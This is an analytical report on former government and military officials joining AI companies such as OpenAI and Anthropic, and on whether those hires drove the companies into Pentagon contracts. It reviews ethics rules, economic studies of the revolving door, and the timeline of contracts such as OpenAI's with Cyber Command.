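The executives disclose their finances on OGE Form 450, which goes only to government ethics officials. The form covers assets, outside jobs, debts and agreements with employers, but does not require the value of each asset. Generals and the most senior civilian officials file public reports under a separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021), so an executive who enters the Army as a lieutenant colonel discloses less to the public than a career officer who becomes a one-star general.

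The Army has not published the results of its legal reviews. It has not listed the tasks that its lawyers approved or rejected, or the matters from which each officer has withdrawn, so outsiders have to trust that the reviews are strict. However, anyone can request a copy of a waiver under section 208, though the agency may withhold some information. A request would show whether the Army had allowed an officer to work on a matter despite a financial interest.

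Recusal also does not keep an executive from learning things that are useful to his company. As an officer, he may hear which weapons are failing, what a general hopes to buy next year and which staff officer is writing the requirement. Federal conduct rules forbid him to use nonpublic information for private gain, but he will still know it when he returns to his company. If the company then prepares the right product early, it will be very hard to tell whether he passed on a secret, was influenced by what he remembered, or guessed well.

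Military.com found "virtually no systemic oversight" of the possible conflict, and its sources in the Pentagon and Congress worried that even honest contracts with these companies would now look like favors and that competing suppliers might be resentful. The Army replies that it separates the officers from purchasing. Howard described several overlapping safeguards to Baker, and Alex Miller, the Army's technology chief, called them "very tight guardrails". The safeguards do more to address the risk of an officer steering a contract than to address his access to plans and people, and that access is part of what makes his advice useful.

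Congress had chances to examine the appointments, but the clearest demand for an investigation came from the Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group. It asked the Pentagon's inspector general to determine whether the appointments broke federal conflict-of-interest laws. The Next Web reported the request but mentioned no result. Unlike journalists and rival companies, an inspector general could compare each officer's confidential disclosures with the work that officer did.

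## What studies have measured about companies that hire former officials

Cooling-off periods make sense only if a former official's contacts are valuable to the next employer. Economists have tried to measure that value by tracking contracts, share prices and lobbying income as people change jobs. They have found that companies often win more government business around the time they hire a recent official, but economists disagree about why.

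### How many former officials companies employ

The most reliable count covers traditional defense contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records to find people who had left the department between 2014 and 2019 and were working for one of 14 large contractors in 2019. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) counted 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials. Only 102 were senior, including 75 generals and admirals. The other 94% were mid-level acquisition officials, who manage programs and contracts and whose moves rarely make the news.

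Weapons makers employed most of the former officials. Raytheon had 315, while five suppliers of mainly commercial goods and services had at most 88 combined. McKesson, a drug distributor among the five, had ten or fewer, although the Pentagon committed $2.7 billion to its contracts that year. A company can evidently sell the Pentagon a great deal without employing many former officials if its product needs little adapting for military use.

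Contractors don't always know which of their employees are former officials. Ten contractors told GAO they employed a total of 816, but tax records showed 1,149. A list based on public information probably misses even more people.

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former Biden officials in the AI industry on August 3, and nine days later the group put the total at over 100. Fewer than half of them, 45, work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The rest are spread more widely because the Project also counts chipmakers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms and consultants with AI clients. Its staff searched for senior people from the administration and relied on professional biographies and government records to check their careers.

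The list is a weak guide to military ties, especially at Meta. According to the Revolving Door Project, all nine people listed for Meta came from the State Department or the White House, and one manages a child safety project. Anthropic's 14 include Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, who runs the company's work with civilian agencies.

The Project also gives no headcounts for the companies. OpenAI has more former Biden officials than Anthropic, but they could still be a smaller share of its staff. GAO calculated this share for the 14 contractors it studied, where the former officials were about 0.11% of the workforce.

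Timing is also a problem, because political appointees usually lose their jobs when the presidency changes parties. Hundreds of Biden's were looking for work in January 2025, just as AI companies were growing quickly. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials too, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI. That is a fair point about the officials' choices, but it does not show that AI companies sought them out more eagerly than other employers did. To show that, the Project would need to know how many of their colleagues went to banks, law firms and universities.

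Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in senior positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018. In an average year, 52% of the companies had at least one senior person who had worked for a federal agency, and 18% had one who had joined within two years of leaving the agency. More of this second group came from the Pentagon than from any other agency.

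### Access, knowledge and favors

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* gives two reasons employers may want former officials: their knowledge of policy and procedure, and their relationships with former colleagues. Economists add a third possibility, that the job is a reward for favors the official did for the company while in office.

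The standard example of a favor is the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer. She agreed to an inflated price in a $23.5 billion deal to lease Boeing aircraft and gave the company confidential information about a competitor. Boeing then hired her. She pleaded guilty to a felony and went to prison.

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the contract records:

| What the company gains | When its contracts should increase | Which agencies should buy more |
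|---|---|---|
| Access to former colleagues | After the hire, and after any ban on contact ends | Mainly the official's old office |
| Knowledge of how government buys | After the hire, even during a ban on contact | Potentially many agencies |
| Favors done in office | Before the hire | The official's old agency |

Taxpayers may get a good product sooner from a company that understands the purchasing rules, but they may end up with a worse one if a company wins the sale through a friend in the office that buys it. Knowledge of the rules and personal connections are hard to separate in practice, because someone who knows how the Army buys software usually also knows the people who buy it.

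### Share prices and lobbying income

Investors seem to value ties to the Pentagon. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, studied people who held Senate-confirmed posts at the Pentagon over six presidential terms, from George H. W. Bush's to Barack Obama's first. They found 85 usable announcements that someone with ties to a listed company would take such a post, and 85 that a company had hired someone who had held one. For each announcement, they estimated how the company's share price would have changed that day if it had followed the market, and compared this with the actual change.

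A company's share price rose 0.82% more than expected when someone from the company was going to the Pentagon, and 0.79% more when a former official was joining the company. The second result is statistically weaker. For a company worth $10 billion, either increase would add about $80 million to its value. The economists also repeated the first test with false dates, up to 150 trading days before the real announcements, and found no effect. The version published in 2014, *The value of the revolving door*, added a check on close competitors and reported the same main result.

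A share price reflects what investors expect, so it cannot show whether or how the company later won a contract. Investors also learn from the hiring of a former defense official that a company wants defense business, and they may be reacting to that plan more than to the person. The evidence on political ties in the United States is mixed. Luechinger and Moser cite an earlier study which found that the share prices of companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney did not move significantly after important news about him.

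The 0.82% figure is also weak evidence about Detachment 201, because it is based on people who took powerful full-time posts. The Army's technology executives serve a few weeks a year at most and may not choose suppliers.

Lobbyists provide cleaner evidence on the value of access, because they can lose a contact suddenly while keeping their knowledge of policy. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by 24% when that senator left office, and stayed down. A working version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), found the same sharp drop for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, which makes it unlikely that the lobbyists were winding down their business in advance.

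The 24% is roughly the value of one contact. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which could have come from expertise, other contacts or loyal clients. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tested expertise and contacts against each other. They found that when politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them followed, which an expert in a single subject would have little reason to do. But they also found a group of experts to whom even politicians of the opposing party listened. Lobbyists earned a premium more consistently for connections than for expertise, according to the abstract of *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*

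### What happens to government contracts

Emery and Faccio provide the broadest evidence on contracts. They followed each company's dealings with each agency year by year and compared the years around a hire with the period three or more years earlier. A company's chance of winning a contract from an agency was 74% to 87% higher in the years after it hired someone who had left that agency within the previous two years. But the average chance was under 3% a year, so the increase amounts to about two percentage points.

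Whether hiring former officials helps a company win contracts seems to depend on how recently they worked at the agency. Companies that hired people who had left an agency more than two years earlier, typically about fourteen, did not win more contracts from it afterward. This is evidence against the idea that companies gained from these people's general talent or prestige.

The chance of a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the hire, as it would be if companies were hiring officials to reward them for favors. But the early increase was not linked to the most powerful officials, who could have done the largest favors. Some companies may instead have hired an official to help carry out a contract they had just won. Contracts did not fall significantly when the former officials left. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do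 more business with it, and they call their main findings descriptive. They favor the "knowledge" explanation, but they count personal connections as knowledge, so the study does not separate know-how from access.

Hiring a former official may also raise what the government pays after a contract is signed. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after such a hire, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mainly in simpler contracts, so project difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The headline of the economists' own summary for general readers, ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), makes a stronger causal claim than their paper does. However, Incerti's *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) cites a study in which Brazilian medical suppliers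 charged the government less if they had hired former officials.

Incerti's own research, on Japan, points more toward access. It covers every civil servant who left the government over one decade and the first job each took afterward. Companies that hired senior officials from the elite economic ministries later received more government loans than similar companies. In interviews, businesspeople and officials valued these recruits' connections but often thought they lacked technical or managerial skill. But Japanese officials are usually generalists who retire at about 60, so they have less specialized knowledge to offer than an American official who has spent years buying software.

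The study closest to the situation of AI companies is the working paper *From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025). It identified 416 former federal officials who joined 340 venture capital firms and then led investments in 1,057 startups or sat on their boards. Software companies were the largest group, and at least three-quarters of the startups had won no federal award in the five years before the investment.

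Good startups may simply attract well-connected investors, so Eliet-Doillet used the government shutdown of 2018–19 to separate the effect of connections from that of quality. Federal employees missed two paychecks during the shutdown, and an unusual number quit. As a result, more former officials were available to startups in industries that dealt with the worst-hit agencies, regardless of the startups' quality. By this method, having a former official as lead investor or director was estimated to bring a startup about $1 million more in federal awards over five years, almost four times the sample's average. But the Pentagon was not among the nine departments that the shutdown disrupted, so the estimate is least informative about former defense officials.

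Eliet-Doillet also used the one-year ban on contacting an old agency to separate the effect of officials' access from that of their knowledge. During the ban, startups won almost nothing from the official's old office, but they did win awards from other parts of the same department and from other departments. Awards from the old office began only after the ban ended. The officials' knowledge therefore seems to have helped everywhere, while their access seems to have helped at the old office once contact was legal. However, the test counts a year from every official's departure, even though the ban applies only to senior officials and the sample includes people of varying seniority. Awards did not rise before the officials arrived, so there was little sign that they had done favors for their future employers.

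Most of the benefit apparently came from the former officials' ability to spot companies that could sell to the government, rather than from turning other companies into suppliers. Startups that a venture firm backed after hiring the official won $0.8 million to $2.5 million more, but Eliet-Doillet found no statistically significant gain for those the firm had already backed.

### Which findings apply to AI companies

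Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had defense sales when it began hiring former officials. The startup study is the best guide to such newcomers, and it suggests that someone who knows the purchasing system can help a company with no record of government sales. Its main result is harder to apply to them, because a venture firm can use a former official to choose among many startups, and an official who joins OpenAI has no such choice to make.

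The finding about recent experience probably applies to AI companies, because agencies' staff and rules change over time regardless of what a company sells. It suggests that Dan Driscoll, who joined OpenAI about two months after leaving the Army, is more likely to help his company win contracts than Patrick Shanahan, who had been out of the Pentagon for about six years when he joined Anthropic's advisory council.

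The research on lobbyists makes the Biden recruits look like a poor way to gain access. Lobbyists lost a quarter of their revenue when senators they were connected to left office, and by 2025 the recruits' most powerful patrons had left office too. A company that wanted access to the White House that year would have done better to hire Republicans. The recruits still knew career officials and understood how agencies work, however, and they could become valuable again under a Democratic president, which worries the Revolving Door Project.

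Favors are harder to rule out, because an official can help a future employer through policy as well as contracts. Nobody at the Pentagon could have steered a contract to OpenAI before the company accepted military work, but that doesn't rule out help through policy. Emery and Faccio cite research showing that patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, but also finance studies that found tough regulators had better job prospects than lenient ones. Studies that measure only contracts would miss favors like the patent examiners'. They would also miss a former official's success in persuading an AI company to loosen its usage policy, because they don't measure what a company is willing to sell.

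No published study appears to measure what former officials have done for frontier AI companies. Researchers have begun to study other ways of influencing AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), for example, examines public comments. The startup study may include some AI firms, but its main estimates do not separate them out. Repeating the contract studies for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would be difficult because four companies are too few for the statistical methods that worked on thousands, and three of the four received their Pentagon awards on the same day. Both American contract studies also rely on the government's main public spending database, which leaves out the flexible agreements that the Pentagon used for all four awards.

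## Did the hires lead companies into defense work or follow it?

There are too few frontier AI companies for a statistical study, so the evidence has to come from the order of events and from differences between the companies. There are four possible explanations for why the hiring and the move into defense work went together, and each predicts something different.

### Four explanations

If former officials persuaded reluctant executives to accept military work, some of them should have been working at a company, with access to its decision-makers, before it changed its rules. Companies that hired many former officials should also have changed their rules earlier or loosened them more than companies that hired few.

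If executives decided first and hired people to carry out the decision, the rule change should come before the hires, and the early recruits should work in sales, contracts and government relations. Internal records would show that the company planned a national security business before it chose anyone to run it.

If a common cause, such as rivalry with China, the need for revenue, fear of spies or the Pentagon's demand for AI, led to both the hires and the defense work, companies with very different staffs should have changed course at about the same time. Signs of that cause should also appear before the hires and the contracts.

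The recruits may also have arrived after the decision to do defense work, but made that work larger and harder to give up. The order of the early dates can't show whether this happened. A better test is whether companies with many former officials later won more business, accepted more of the Pentagon's terms or found it harder to stop than similar companies without them.

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. OpenAI's leaders could have noticed the Pentagon's demand, hired Katrina Mulligan to meet it, and then done more military work than they had intended because she was good at her job.

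### The dates side by side

| Company | Early defense work | Rule change | Senior recruits | Board, trust or council seats | Pentagon frontier AI award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2023: helps with DARPA contest | January 10, 2024 | 2021: Anna Makanju. February 2024: Katrina Mulligan | May 2021: Will Hurd. June 2024: Paul Nakasone | June 16, 2025 |
| Anthropic | August 2023: helps with DARPA contest. November 2024: Palantir agreement | June 2024 | Before June 2024: Michael Sellitto. By May 2025: Tarun Chhabra | Until December 2023: Jason Matheny. June 2025: Richard Fontaine. August 2025: advisory council | July 14, 2025 |
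| Meta | May 2025: headset partnership with Anduril | November 4, 2024 | Early 2025: seeks former Pentagon officials | April 2025: Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser | None in 2025 |
| Google | By 2018: Project Maven. December 2022: shared cloud contract | February 4, 2025 | 2020: Josh Marcuse | From 2016: Eric Schmidt, an Alphabet director, also chairs a Pentagon board | July 14, 2025 |
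| xAI | None announced before the award | None announced | None announced before the award | None announced before the award | July 14, 2025 |

Four companies loosened their rules within thirteen months, although their staffs had little in common. Google had employed people to sell to the Pentagon for about five years, while Meta had not yet started looking for them. A common cause could explain this pattern, and so could imitation, because each company that moved made the step less risky for the next. But imitation does not explain OpenAI's decision, because it was the first of the four to move.

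Mulligan joined OpenAI within weeks of its rule change. Senior hires usually negotiate for a while before they start, so the company may well have been talking to her while the ban was still in force. Such early talks would support the view that the executives decided first, because a job candidate has little say over a company's rules, and a company looking for a national security specialist in late 2023 must already have been considering national security work.

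Will Hurd and Anna Makanju arrived much earlier. OpenAI kept the ban throughout Hurd's two years on the board. Makanju, formerly of the National Security Council, is harder to rule out as an influence because she was still at OpenAI in January 2024 and publicly defended the new policy. Explaining the policy was part of her job as policy chief, so her defense does not show that she proposed it. But she is the only person with a national security background publicly known to have held a senior position there at the time. If she did press for the change, something else probably helped her succeed in 2023, since the ban had stayed in place for the previous two years.

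### What had changed by 2023

The Pentagon had started to take generative AI seriously. In mid-2023 it set up Task Force Lima to study whether the technology was reliable enough to be useful. The group took almost 18 months to give a cautious endorsement, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The study began before OpenAI's rule change and before any of the company's 2024 national security recruits joined.

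Spending data also suggest that military demand for AI was growing, though modestly. Fortune (2024) found that the Pentagon awarded about $670 million to nearly 323 companies for AI projects in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, or roughly $2 million per company on average. The total was some 20% more than in 2021 and 2022. Fortune also reported that most of the military's work with generative AI in late 2024 was still small projects and tests.

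Such sums could hardly have drawn OpenAI into defense work on their own. The $200 million ceiling on its 2025 award equaled 2% of the $10 billion a year it said it was earning. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still showed only the original $2 million or so as committed. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. The record may leave out money that the Pentagon committed in other ways.

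OpenAI evidently hoped for more. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*). The revenue that executives expected from later contracts therefore remains a plausible cause.

Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West, two critics of the 2024 rule change, pointed out to The Intercept that Microsoft's military business gave OpenAI a further commercial reason to remove the ban. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, but no public document shows that Microsoft asked for the change.

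Fear of spies explains why companies hired national security officials for corporate security jobs, and it partly explains Nakasone's appointment. It does not explain why a company would allow military use of its models or employ someone to negotiate with the Pentagon.

Kevin Weil's Army commission came too late to have led to OpenAI's 2025 award. The Pentagon announced the award three days after he took his oath, and the next day an official said that agreements with other frontier companies would follow within weeks. A former Pentagon contracting official, quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), said that all the companies except xAI had been under consideration for months.

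### What the other companies rule out

xAI shows that a company could win a Pentagon award without a roster of retired officials. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, gave it the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and said it wanted the technology and talent of the leading American AI companies. Identical ceilings suggest that the Pentagon was buying from a category of company, not rewarding the ones with the best contacts.

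But xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had connections in government. The contracting official said the company's award "came out of nowhere," and Senator Warren asked the Pentagon whether anyone had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government. The award is therefore evidence against the claim that AI companies needed former officials, but much weaker evidence on whether they needed friends in power.

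Anthropic's refusal to permit "any lawful use" of Claude shows that a company can employ many former officials and still refuse a Pentagon request. Those officials could have influenced earlier decisions, such as the custom models and the looser rules for national security customers. They may even have argued for the refusal, since former officials know better than most people how broadly "lawful" can be interpreted.

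Some of Anthropic's government work may predate nearly all of its known national security hires. Poulson writes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic had collaborated with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency since at least late 2023. He also says it hired a former Palantir employee, Steve Sloss, to pitch to American intelligence agencies, but gives no date. Anthropic had few publicly known links to the agencies in late 2023. One was Jason Matheny, a former intelligence official who was still a trustee, but there is no public evidence that he arranged the work.

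Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term before OpenAI did and removed some of the restrictions built into their models, according to Albergotti (2026), *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the term. It agreed in February 2026 but kept ChatGPT's standard safeguards, while Anthropic never agreed.

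Former officials therefore do not seem to have determined which companies accepted the terms. xAI, with no prominent recruits, accepted early, while the two companies with the best-known recruits hesitated or refused. Four cases are too few, and the companies differ in too many other ways, to show that former officials make companies more cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic had employees who cared a great deal about the issue. Albergotti reported that some at OpenAI wanted the deal for a competitive reason, because they didn't want to leave the military to xAI's Grok.

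Meta and Google are less informative. Meta opened Llama to the military before it tried to hire people to sell to the Pentagon, which fits the view that hiring followed the decision. Google's defense sales staff could have pressed it to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but they did not start its military business, which goes back to Project Maven.

### OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command

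The known contract most likely to have been won through a recruit's connections is OpenAI's with Cyber Command, which Nakasone led until February 2024. HigherGov (2025) lists it as a prototype agreement for "AI platform training" that began on October 16, 2025, and ran for a year. It was worth $3.5 million, all committed at the start. The description probably means teaching the command's staff to use OpenAI's products, though the record gives no details.

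The contract came twenty months after Nakasone retired and sixteen months after he joined OpenAI's board. His knowledge of the command was recent, and studies of other industries have found recent experience most valuable. The one-year ban on contacting his old command had ended, although he still could not lobby its generals. Poulson called the contract OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government.

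No document or named witness connects Nakasone to the contract. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had addressed a real or apparent conflict of interest, and the company did not reply. That doesn't prove Nakasone was involved, but OpenAI could easily have said whether he was.

The record lists the agreement as "competed" through a solicitation open to all. This is some evidence against a private favor, but the entry for the number of bidders is "not applicable", so readers can't tell whether OpenAI beat any competitors. In one common version of the flexible agreements that the Pentagon uses for AI, companies pitch their ideas in short papers, slides and video demonstrations, and officials can choose among them without scoring them against fixed criteria. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such agreements had benefits but were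 also ideal for sweetheart deals.

The contract was worth only $3.5 million, which suggests that Nakasone did not help secure it. A director of a company with billions in revenue would have little reason to risk his reputation for that amount, unless he expected the contract to lead to something bigger. Cyber Command also had ordinary reasons to want the product, since other parts of the Pentagon were trying the same technology at the time.

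He could have helped OpenAI without doing anything, because officers who had served under him may have trusted the company more with him on its board. That benefit of his appointment would break no rules and leave no record in emails or calendars.

Poulson pointed out that the contract was active in March 2026, when OpenAI said the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use its services. But Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the statement could be accurate even though one of Nakasone's two former organizations was a customer.

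Nakasone's board seat would look much less important if Cyber Command also bought similar training from Google or Anthropic that autumn. But such agreements are hard to trace. Viewing this one in the government's database requires an account, and others like it may exist that nobody has noticed.

### The argument that networks mattered most

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the broadest argument that networks mattered, saying that money and relationships helped technology companies return to working with the Pentagon. Between 2022 and 2024, the nine AI companies it examined and their employees increased by about 60% their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. The companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade.

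On this view, searching for a recruit who arrived just before a rule change misses most of the network, which also includes investors, donors, advisory board members and industry figures who take government jobs. Michael Obadal, for example, left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. DW reported that it included a startup called Reflection but left out Anthropic, even though Anthropic has a council of former officials. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at one of Reflection's investors and led the deal.

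Tarun Chhabra, before he joined Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt had both held official posts in which they helped shape what agencies bought and how. This weakens the idea that government demand was an independent cause of both the hires and the defense work.

A network this wide can explain almost any contract. If awards to companies with former generals and to companies with a friend of the president both count as evidence, it is hard to think of an award that would count against the theory. The theory also explains little about the role of people on the AI companies' own boards and staffs. Reflection's case suggests that, if connections mattered there at all, ties to the current president's family help more than ties to earlier administrations. And China's progress, ChatGPT's success and the war in Ukraine would have interested the Pentagon in AI regardless of whom its officials knew.

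The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) provides more specific evidence from over 400 pages of contract documents. All four companies with 2025 awards agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies had been "far more closely integrated" into this work than outsiders had understood.

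Such an arrangement benefits from people who know both sides, such as a former Pentagon official who can work out what a commander needs and which parts of a briefing matter to engineers. But xAI's agreement included the same exchange of information as the others, so a company did not need prominent recruits to get it. The Pentagon probably wanted these terms from every supplier.

### The argument that the hires followed

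Most of the dates support the view that the companies hired people to pursue business they already wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their rules before their best-known recruits arrived. Commenting on Dan Driscoll's appointment, American University professor Gwanhoo Lee told Rogelberg that OpenAI was putting resources into a sector where it saw high demand. On that view, Driscoll, Mulligan and the others resemble the regional managers a company hires when it enters a new country.

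The argument leaves out that a company hires a regional manager because it expects that person to make a difference. If OpenAI's executives decided in 2023 to work with the military, that decision does not explain how far the company went. The examples they gave were cybersecurity and veterans' health, but within three years the company had agreements covering drone defense and classified networks.

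The recruits don't necessarily explain OpenAI's move onto classified networks either. Google and xAI made the same move without recruiting as publicly. The former officials enlarged the work only if OpenAI went further or faster than it would have without them, and the best place to look for evidence of this is its agreement of February 27, 2026.

Burke credits Joseph Larson with helping to win that agreement because Pentagon officials reportedly contacted him and a deal followed within hours. Documents obtained since then make the speed less surprising. OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed an expanded version of their existing contract on February 6, according to The Intercept, and three days later OpenAI announced that the military would get ChatGPT under the "all lawful uses" term. Larson may have saved time in a crisis, but the two sides had already agreed on a lot.

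Former officials may have had more influence on the terms than on whether there was a deal. Sam Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" closely followed existing Pentagon policy, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted. Mulligan and Sasha Baker would have known that policy well, and wording the Pentagon already used was easier for it to accept. But the Pentagon's lawyers could equally have suggested the wording. OpenAI's contract has a section on "System Oversight" that does not appear in the released documents for Google or xAI. However, the government blacked out the whole section, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified networks when it published its report.

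The same agreement lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military commands, including in "warfighting support settings". This probably does more than any adviser to make the work hard to reverse. Once officers depend on a system and engineers sit beside them to maintain it, ending the contract disrupts both organizations. Anthropic's models had become similarly difficult to remove, but the company still refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon still ordered its products out.

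Public appearances are weaker evidence of reinforcement. In April 2025 Nakasone, who runs an institute at Vanderbilt University, interviewed Altman at the university's annual summit on modern conflict (Vanderbilt University, *Sam Altman on future AI*, 2025). Altman said OpenAI was "proud to and really wants to engage in national security areas," SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The interview gave Altman a sympathetic setting in which to address potential customers. But OpenAI had announced its partnership with Anduril four months earlier, so Altman was describing a policy the company had already adopted.

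### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI's board minutes and internal messages from 2023 would be the most useful records. They could show who first proposed removing the words "military and warfare", why, and whether Makanju, Microsoft or the DARPA contest came up. Drafts of the new policy would show whether anyone suggested a narrower exception and why the company rejected it. Evidence that Makanju or Hurd argued for military work while Altman resisted would greatly strengthen the view that recruits caused the turn to military work. A business plan written before OpenAI contacted Mulligan would support the view that executives decided first.

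Hiring records would show what happened in the months before each person's start date. A job description for Mulligan's post would show whether OpenAI wanted someone to win contracts, write limits on military use, or both. The records of Nakasone's appointment would show whether the directors discussed military customers or only the security of the company's models. At Anthropic, the equivalent records would cover the June 2024 exceptions and any earlier work with the CIA.

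For the Cyber Command contract, the most important records are the list of companies that applied, the officials' evaluations and any messages between Nakasone and the command. OpenAI's records should show whether he withdrew from discussions of the contract. If a better offer from another company received low scores and Nakasone then called the command, that would suggest he influenced the award. If OpenAI clearly had the best proposal, it would not have needed his influence to win, though he could still have had some.

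In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren requested some of the equivalent records for xAI, asking the Pentagon for its agreement with the company and all communications about it, according to her office (2026). The communications matter more because they could show how the Pentagon came to consider xAI, while the agreement would show only what the company promised.

Even contracts can leave the facts in dispute. One document the Pentagon gave The Intercept called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a military request. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then said it was not the final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. If that is true, the company's negotiators limited what the military received, and former officials can be hired to do that too. Neither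 side has released the signed text, and the corresponding passage is blacked out in the later agreement of February 27.

The public can request the Pentagon's records under freedom of information law, but not a private company's minutes. The minutes usually become public only if a court or Congress demands them, or if someone leaks them.
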